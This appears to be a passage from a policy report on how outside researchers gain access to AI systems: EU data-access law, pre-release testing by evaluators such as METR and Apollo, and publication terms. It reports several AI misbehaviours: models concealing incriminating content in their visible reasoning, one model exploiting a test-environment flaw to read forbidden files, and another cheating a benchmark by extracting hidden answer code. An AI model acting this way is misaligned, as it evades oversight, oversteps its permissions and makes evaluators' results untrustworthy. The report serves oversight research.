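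Accounts conflict on whether regulators have approved any requests for vetted access. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But in her keynote, which Bruns wrote up on 16 September, Weller said that regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Weller's account is later, and she was in a good position to know because GESIS advises applicants.

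Article 40(4) was therefore close to a year old without a confirmed case of a researcher receiving data. Social Science One's researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data, so the legal route is not yet slower than the voluntary one. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses a valid request, an advantage Social Science One lacked.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the Commission's first penalty under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to public data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

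The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, and limited how much data researchers could get and for how long. X's terms also banned researchers from using software to collect public posts directly from the site (scraping).

X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and remove the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. The European Commission gave the company six months from July 2026 to carry this out, followed by an independent audit (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points, although a board of national regulators had considered it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit.

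X is also challenging the fine in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. The Commission said it was ready to defend its decision. If X wins on the data access findings, researchers will lose an important precedent for their right to public data.

Even after a company grants access, the data can be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri created test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the apps showed them. They then searched for the same posts with the companies' official research tools. Meta's tool excluded 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political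 content.

The tools also removed details about each post. TikTok sends 186 pieces of information to a user's browser but gives researchers only 32. The missing details include labels that show how the company moderates and ranks posts, so a researcher with approved access could learn much less about the company's actions than about its users'. Bekavac and Palmieri discovered that these details were missing only because they had collected their own data to compare, which is a strong argument for protecting scraping even when an official tool exists.

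The Commission also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in June 2025. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and sharing data with researchers.

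The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, and its search feature had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But ChatGPT can also answer from what its model learned in training. Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Act covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election, taken from Politico's reporting. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation may be more likely in that conversation.

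Vermeulen and Lemoine read the Act more broadly. It requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one such system. Snapchat's example is less encouraging for researchers, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, which they wrote before the designation. They argue that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even without going online, since people use it to find information that its model absorbed from the web. That describes people's habits well but is harder to reconcile with the legal definition, because a model that answers from its training isn't searching any websites. The paper cites an estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If that is still roughly right, more than half of queries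 may fall outside the Act.

OpenAI could ask a court to overturn the designation, but other companies have had little success. Amazon and Zalando lost in the General Court and have appealed. The same court rejected a challenge from the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

Article 40(12) may be of limited use for studying ChatGPT, because its answers are private. OpenAI will have to publish an archive of its advertisements, which will matter more as it introduces advertising in Europe. But a researcher's own test conversations probably don't count as public data, so the Act doesn't replace a safe harbour for people who want to attack the model.

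Article 40(4) is more promising. The team that compared a chatbot's advice on medicine doses in Spanish and English could find out how often the answers were wrong using an ordinary account. With OpenAI's records, it could also find out how many people in Spain and Ireland ask such questions, which websites the answers rely on, and whether an update made the advice worse. Public health is on the Act's list of risks, and a question that triggers a web search clearly involves the designated service.

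Researchers could also ask for the results of OpenAI's experiments with new search features, or for logs of changes to its safeguards. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest studying how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources, since media pluralism is another interest the Act protects. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so these requests would probably go to the Irish regulator that refused the TikTok application.

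The Act covers serious harm to mental well-being, so a vetted researcher studying emotional dependence could ask to use a secure system to repeat OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues. But OpenAI could argue that the most relevant conversations fall outside the designation, because a lonely person talking to ChatGPT usually isn't searching the web.

Requests for model internals are doubtful for a different reason. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither Article 40 nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that companies exploit this by narrowing the term to predefined sets of anonymous totals. The delegated act's examples of data include records of how a company's algorithms moderate content, but not AI model weights. A researcher could argue that weights are data too, but OpenAI would probably reply that sharing them would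 threaten its security and trade secrets, and the regulator would have to take that seriously. A request for test results and change logs is more likely to succeed.

Some of the risks that most concern AI safety researchers are not on the Act's list of risks. Help with making a biological weapon might count as a threat to public security or public health, but a model that deceives its testers or resists being switched off is harder to fit into a listed category. The right to request data also applies only to services designated under the Act. As of September 2026, the only designated search engines besides ChatGPT were Google's and Microsoft's, so researchers couldn't use Article 40 to compare ChatGPT with Anthropic's Claude.

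### The AI Act, Britain and the United States

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data about how people use a popular service. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with dangerous models, but it gives researchers no comparable right to examine them. It also uses the term "systemic risk", which there means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, and appoint outside experts to help. Academics who aren't appointed have no right to apply for the same access.

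In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a data access scheme for researchers who study online safety, but nobody gets access until ministers write the detailed rules. A taskforce led by Katharine Dommett of the University of Sheffield and Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge published its recommendations in September 2026. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to getting the social media data they need, and outlined steps towards a more secure system of access, according to Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

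*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) gives a practical reason for such a scheme. Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, and the British government expects similar measures in the UK. The concern is that, without data from Meta, outsiders won't be able to establish whether these protections work. The same problem would arise if an AI developer announced new safeguards for teenagers who use its chatbot.

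In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2023. The bill drew on a proposal by Nathaniel Persily, a co-founder of Social Science One. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and large platforms would have had to supply data to approved projects. The bill expired without a vote in the full Senate. The FRONTIER Act instead relies mainly on auditors and verification organisations that developers choose.

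American academics can use the European system because applicants for non-public data don't have to be based in the EU. But their research must concern risks within the EU, and the regulator may impose extra conditions before personal data leaves Europe. A professor in Ohio could therefore apply for records of how ChatGPT answers voters in France, but has no equivalent right to the records for Ohio.

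## Testing models before release

The EU's data rights cover services that people already use. Academics need an invitation from the developer to test a model before release, and developers have mostly invited other kinds of organisation.

### From invitation to system card

Developers choose who tests their models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which compared how eight developers had tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models of that generation, reports that Google selects outside groups for their knowledge of a subject and pays them for their time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models and be independent, which rules out those who own shares in the company. This would exclude some professors, since many frontier AI experts own shares in it.

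The two sides then sign a contract, which usually includes a confidentiality agreement. The contract may also specify whether the developer can keep the tester's questions. A developer that keeps them could use them to improve its next model's score, as critics feared with FrontierMath. Anthropic said publicly that its outside testers used a setting under which it stored nothing, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible.

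The developer then gives testers online access to one or more checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers access to early checkpoints and the final candidates. At least one tester could also use a version with its filters switched off and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

The version that assessors test may differ from the one customers get. Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the weakness was fixed.

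METR assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with fewer restrictions than Anthropic's public version, could automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes METR's findings at length. METR's main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR also ran three tests of its own. The model generally beat public models, but it fell short of experts on the two tests that required the most judgement.

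METR concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion depends heavily on figures that METR had few ways to check. METR also said it had not set out to check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's own policies.

Some developers publish less of a tester's report. OpenAI agrees on excerpts with its testers and has the final say on what goes into the system card. Google's own experts rate the severity of the testers' findings and write the report.

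### Who takes part

Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5. Four were non-profits (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI), three were companies (Pattern Labs, Gray Swan and Microsoft), and two were government institutes, one British and one American. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute lists only Apollo Research and the UK institute as outside testers.

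The 2026 system cards credit similar organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists tests by METR, the UK institute and the company Andon Labs. SecureBio, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and several companies, including Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics, helped develop tests that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on testing whether attackers could hijack the model with hidden instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of these organisations is a university.

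Individual academics may still have taken part. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recruited specialists in virology and chemical defence, and five biologists with doctorates joined a planning exercise on crop disease. The card lists their expertise but not their employers. A professor on such a panel has a much smaller role than METR's, contributing knowledge while the company or its contractor designs the exercise and reports the result.

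Other developers disclose less. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they had used outside testers but did not name them, so it is unclear whether these included universities. The institute's comparison has no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### How long testers get

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect test periods from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked the results. The table combines those figures with METR's account of its work on Mythos 5.1.

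| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
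| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Many developers don't disclose how long their testers had, so these periods may not be typical. The periods also include weekends. SecureBio had eight days, from 2 to 9 April, to assess two checkpoints, and only six were weekdays. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, which allowed 17 weekdays.

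In one to three weeks, a tester can run tests it already has and look for obvious faults. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers usually have too little time to design new methods, adapt old ones to the model or repeat tests that failed. Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and the model came out on 5 February. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

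Research on people is even harder to fit in. The MIT Media Lab's trial of ChatGPT ran for 28 days, longer than any test in the table, not counting the time needed to recruit participants and get ethics approval. A university could design the study, get approval and recruit volunteers in advance, but it would need to know roughly when the model was coming.

Longer tests require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to it. Yet xAI reported giving testers more than five weeks, and Google reported giving them between three and five. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this.

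### What each level of access can support

Giving testers more time does not remove the limits of black-box access that Casper and colleagues described in 2024. Testers who find no problems may still have missed a prompt that would have revealed one.

Based on this argument, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels as a way to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

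| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs from several versions, including ones without filters or training to refuse, with the model's reasoning visible | Basic facts about the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own tests |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, the probabilities of each output, and the responses of safety filters | A detailed description of how the company ran its tests |
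| 3 | Activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output) and the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |

They suggest level 1 for minor updates, level 2 for large gains in ability, and level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test.

Suppose a university team wants to show that an AI agent rarely lies about failure. The team creates 500 situations in which the agent has failed at a task and must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it succeeded. The team hopes to claim that in each situation the agent falsely answers "yes" less than once in 100,000 times.

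At level 1 the team can only ask repeatedly and count the answers. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the team would have about a 5% chance of seeing no false answers in 300,000 tries (0.99999^300,000). To make its claim with 95% confidence, it would need about 300,000 answers per situation with none false, or 150 million in all. Google capped the number of queries its testers could send, and a team with a similar cap could not send nearly that many.

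At level 2 the team can read the probability of "yes" directly. Models usually output the natural logarithm of a probability, so a figure of −13.8 for one situation would mean a probability of e^−13.8, or about one in a million, which is well below the limit. The team needs one query for each situation, or 500 in total.

This calculation works only if the agent answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on what it has just written, so the team has to sample many lines of reasoning and average the results. The team could still miss a rare line of reasoning that leads to a lie. The claim also covers only the 500 situations the team thought of. At level 3 the team could use gradients to search systematically for other situations where the agent lies, though the search would not prove that none exist.

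Visible reasoning is a major benefit of level 1, but it may be becoming less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at this. Both findings strengthen the case for examining a model's internals.

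In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged level 2 clearly feasible for companies. They thought it was unlikely to pose significant security risks, and they expected existing technical and legal safeguards to address most of the remaining risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3 on a closed model.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

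Evaluators need relevant technical expertise, either academic or professional, so a university team is eligible in principle. Evaluators must also follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing power and engineering support. It must not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission.

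The Code lists activations, gradients and versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of access, but its standard is only that access be "appropriate". That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their levels 1, 2 and 3, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. The Code is more specific about time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5, less than a third of that time, and METR had half of it with Mythos 5.1.

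The exemption for developers that can't find evaluators could become a loophole, because a company that sets security conditions few outsiders can meet will find few suitable candidates. Whether the exemption stays narrow depends partly on what security companies can reasonably demand.

### The security objection

Developers worry that outsiders could leak or steal some of their most valuable property. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally pass technical knowledge from one to another.

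Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) answer this objection in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written on behalf of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They conclude that outside access needs protections matched to each kind of test and that a blanket restriction is unnecessary.

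The taskforce rated how much each type of access could contribute to threats such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. It rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, and sending prompts and reading evaluation results as the least risky, though no type of access was free of risk. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues accept that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples did not involve evaluators.

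Their list of safeguards makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, including secure computing environments that data can't leave, restricted connections for each test, and accounts that expire automatically. Most of the other safeguards are joint responsibilities, and none falls on the evaluator alone. Under this arrangement, a university would not need to store a model's weights, so the LLaMA leak is a poor argument against letting academics work on the developer's own system.

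The taskforce did not consider universities separately, but it is possible to estimate which of the shared safeguards a typical one could meet.

| Safeguard | Within a typical university's reach? |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys, staff training and secure storage | Yes, at modest cost |
| Access that ends on a fixed date | Yes, because the developer can close the account |
| Prompt notice of a breach or a dangerous finding | Yes, if someone is on call at weekends and in holidays |
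| A security assessment before the test | Probably, for a few isolated machines, but not for an open department |
| Screening of everyone involved | Difficult for a laboratory with visiting researchers and a changing group of students |
| Destruction of data after the test | Feasible, but in conflict with rules that require researchers to keep their records |
| A promise not to use what they learn to compete | Difficult for a department that builds its own language models |

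The first four would cover a small team that sends prompts to a model through a restricted connection. Universities that already handle confidential medical or defence research could probably do more. A sensible compromise on data destruction would be for the developer or a third party to keep the records securely, so that someone could check the findings later.

A university also has to protect its own computers from the model. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in the test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A department would take a larger risk by testing agents on a shared server than on an isolated machine.

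### Evaluators inside the company

Some specialist evaluators now think that testing a nearly finished model is the wrong approach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5 widely when outside testers finished their work. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the argument, but the timing of the GPT-5 tests supports its point about harm before release.

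In October 2026, Anthropic started giving METR such access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

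OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Evaluators who work on the developer's premises have much less security work to do, because the developer supplies the equipment and controls the network. They can also follow a model through its development instead of seeing it only for a week at the end. But this arrangement suits full-time specialists better than professors who have to teach, and it makes evaluators depend more on the developer's daily cooperation. A university could release a researcher for a year to do this work, ideally on a salary the developer doesn't pay.

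Academics could also help test models without working on site at the company. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that access, expertise and repeatable tests all matter. A university laboratory could spend a year developing a test on public models and then give it to an evaluator who has only ten days with an unreleased model.

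## Publishing results from confidential tests

The contract governs what an evaluator can tell the public after testing an unreleased model. Specialist evaluators have started to publish their contract terms, which show what a university would have to negotiate.

### What each side wants

Academics are expected to describe their methods, share their data so that others can repeat the work, and publish whatever they find. Developers want to keep a model secret until launch, protect their trade secrets and leave out details that would help a criminal.

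Secrecy before launch is the easiest of these to accept because it ends on a known date, but it requires unusual discipline until then. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A university laboratory where everyone presents results at a weekly meeting would have to change that practice.

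Trade secrets are harder because a paper's methods section may need to include them. Anthropic gives computing and training details as examples of information it considers commercially sensitive. An academic who finds that a change in training made a model more deceptive can't explain the result without describing the change. Hurel and colleagues list reverse engineering among developers' main worries, and a good methods section could help a competitor do it.

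Leaving out methods can make a result meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a software task could be, in hours of human work, before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Any one of these figures alone would have misled readers. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement.

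Academics and developers often agree that dangerous details should not be published. A team that studies whether a model helps with biological weapons does not want to publish the model's best answers. It can publish the scores and the grading rules, and let a few vetted reviewers read the transcripts. Replication is harder, because the team tested a version without safeguards that may never be released to the public.

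### What evaluators have agreed to

A confidentiality agreement forbids the tester from revealing what the company has shared. Pre-publication review lets the company read a draft first. The company may be limited to removing confidential facts, or the tester may need its approval for the whole text.

METR agreed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol would need approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the GPT-5.6 Sol review was only a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions and did not soften the report's tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

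The cuts could be small in practice. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions, but another researcher would want those extracts to check how METR had interpreted them.

Other agreements in 2026 gave evaluators more freedom than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol:

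| Assessment | What the company could do | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or reject the report | Anything that depended only on public information |
| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without explanation | That a redaction mattered, if METR judged it highly relevant |
| METR on Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
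| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding was unfavourable | How redactions limited its conclusions |

The second row refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without the companies' knowledge. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval. However, a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then dropped out.

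METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies put pressure on its judgement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and free use of models. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping a weak claim is normal editing, but a reader might well want to know which company was doing worst.

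### Removing facts without changing conclusions

Universities should let a company redact facts from a paper, such as the number of chips it used. They should not let the company approve the conclusions, because it could then delete a sentence that calls its safety case inadequate.

METR's work on Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can see confidential material and still publish criticism. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

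A company can let assessors publish all their conclusions while withholding most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, it had said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

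METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation. A journal's reviewers would also have to trust it, as with sensitive platform data, unless they signed their own confidentiality agreements and read the full version on the developer's premises.

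Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That is the right rule, but damaging findings are often confidential too. Suppose an evaluator found that a company's monitoring had missed a third of the incidents it was meant to catch. The company could object that publishing the figure would help attackers, and might be right. Someone other than the company needs to decide such cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes and another for disclosure periods.

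The right to describe the contract is valuable in itself. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain the conditions and limits of their work an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions for its staff and what it expects to publish from a six-week project. Once an evaluator has announced its terms, the company can't quietly tighten them. Readers can also object early, as many safety researchers did to OpenAI's programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

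### University rules on secret research

Unlike a non-profit, a professor usually can't decide which terms to accept, because the research contract is between the company and the university. The university's contracts office applies rules written long before chatbots existed.

Many research universities refuse projects whose results must stay secret. MIT, for example, keeps classified research off its main campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory. Such policies usually allow a short delay while a sponsor checks for confidential information or files a patent, but they don't let the sponsor veto publication. The approval clause that METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be a problem at many universities. They would be more likely to accept a clause that let the company redact its own secrets.

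A professor might avoid the rule by working for the developer as a private consultant. The university's lawyers would then probably not help in a dispute, and the professor could not normally bring students or laboratory equipment into the project. Readers should treat the result as a consultant's report, even if the university's name appears under the title.

American export controls are another obstacle. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The rules exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results the team intends and is free to publish. A sponsor may still review the manuscript to protect patents or to catch proprietary information that it supplied. But if the sponsor can hold back the team's own results for other reasons, the exclusion no longer covers those results. A good evaluation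 contract similarly lets the sponsor check facts but not approve conclusions.

A project that loses the exclusion is still legal, but the university would have to find out whether the technology is on a control list and, if so, whether a foreign student needs a licence to work with it. A computer science department with many foreign doctoral students may decide this is too much trouble. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so confidential training code from the developer could be subject to export controls even if the contract lets the team publish every result.

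Doctoral students have the most to lose from secrecy. A student must write a thesis that examiners can read and that the university library normally makes public. Universities often let students delay its release, but a student who can't show the main chapter to employers is at a disadvantage, and a chapter with most of its evidence redacted might not pass. Students are safer basing the thesis on a test developed with public models and treating its use on an unreleased model as a bonus.

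### A publication calendar

Suppose a university team gets three weeks with an unreleased model, which is about the longest period METR has had. The contract gives the developer 60 days to review the manuscript, and peer review then takes five months.

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1–21 March | The team tests the model | – |
| 28 March | The developer releases the model | 0 |
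| 30 April | The team sends the developer its manuscript | 33 |
| 29 June | The 60-day review ends | 93 |
| 1 July | The team submits the paper to a journal | 95 |
| 10 July | The developer releases a successor | 104 |
| 1 December | The journal accepts the paper | 248 |

The gap of 104 days between models is realistic, since it matches the time between METR's reports on GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025). On this calendar, the journal accepts the paper almost five months after the developer has replaced the model. The paper may still be useful, because its results give later researchers a baseline and the successor could have the same fault. But it comes too late for anyone deciding in April whether to use the model in a hospital, and nobody can repeat the work if the developer withdraws the old version in the autumn.

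The team doesn't have to wait until December to publish everything:

- Before the test, it can publish its method and the results from public models. If the questions must stay secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The team could later prove that it had not changed the questions to suit the results.
- On release day, it can publish a one-page statement of its main conclusion, the version it tested, the time it had and the terms it accepted. METR's GPT-5 report came out on the day of the model's release, six days after METR gave OpenAI preliminary results, so a company can review a text quickly when it wants to.
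- In April, it can repeat the black-box tests on the public model through an ordinary account. METR was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that depended only on information that had become public, and a university should get the same right in writing. The results may differ because the public version has more safeguards.
- On 30 June, it can post the full paper online as a preprint, without waiting for the journal.

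The preprint would appear only ten days before the successor. With a 30-day review, the team could post it on 31 May, 40 days before the successor. Shortening the developer's review is therefore one of the most useful changes a university can negotiate, and it does the developer little harm because the model is already public by then.

### Remedies from other fields

University hospitals have negotiated similar terms with drug companies for decades. A typical clinical trial contract gives the sponsor a month or two to comment, with extra time if it needs to file a patent, and then lets the researchers publish whether or not it agrees. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, had a contract that instead required the sponsor's written consent to publish. Dong found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as the sponsor's brand, Synthroid. After the company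 invoked the consent clause, Dong withdrew the paper from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. The journal published it in April 1997. Contracts for AI testing should state that the developer's silence counts as consent once the comment period ends, so that a slow legal review can't block publication.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to avoid agreements that limit their access to a study's data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. Medical journals can also ask to see the agreements in confidence. If AI conferences adopted the same policy, a professor could tell a developer that they would reject the paper if the contract gave the developer a veto over publication. This would give more bargaining power only to researchers who need to publish in journals or at conferences. METR publishes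 on its own website, so it would gain none.

Security researchers set a deadline when they report a software flaw. Google's Project Zero gives the maker 90 days to fix it. If a fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the fix. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. An AI evaluator could publish a similar notice without helping anyone exploit the finding. The public would then know the finding existed, and a company could no longer suppress the report unnoticed.

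*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that criminals could copy. It is less reasonable for a conclusion that the company's evidence of safety is weak, because attackers can't use that conclusion and the public may want to know it before the launch. Contracts should delay publication for repairs only when someone could exploit the finding.

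Regulators can have access to results that companies leave out of public reports. Drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of the trials behind an application, including trials they never publish. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files with journal articles in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). Of 74 trials, the FDA had judged 38 positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

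An AI evaluator could likewise send its unredacted report to a government body and the developer on the same day, as the FRONTIER Act would require of verification organisations. Officials could then check whether the evidence that Anthropic removed supports METR's conclusions. They would need enough expertise to understand the evidence and enough security to protect it. The public would still not see it, so sharing the report with government can supplement a fixed review period but can't replace it.

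### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

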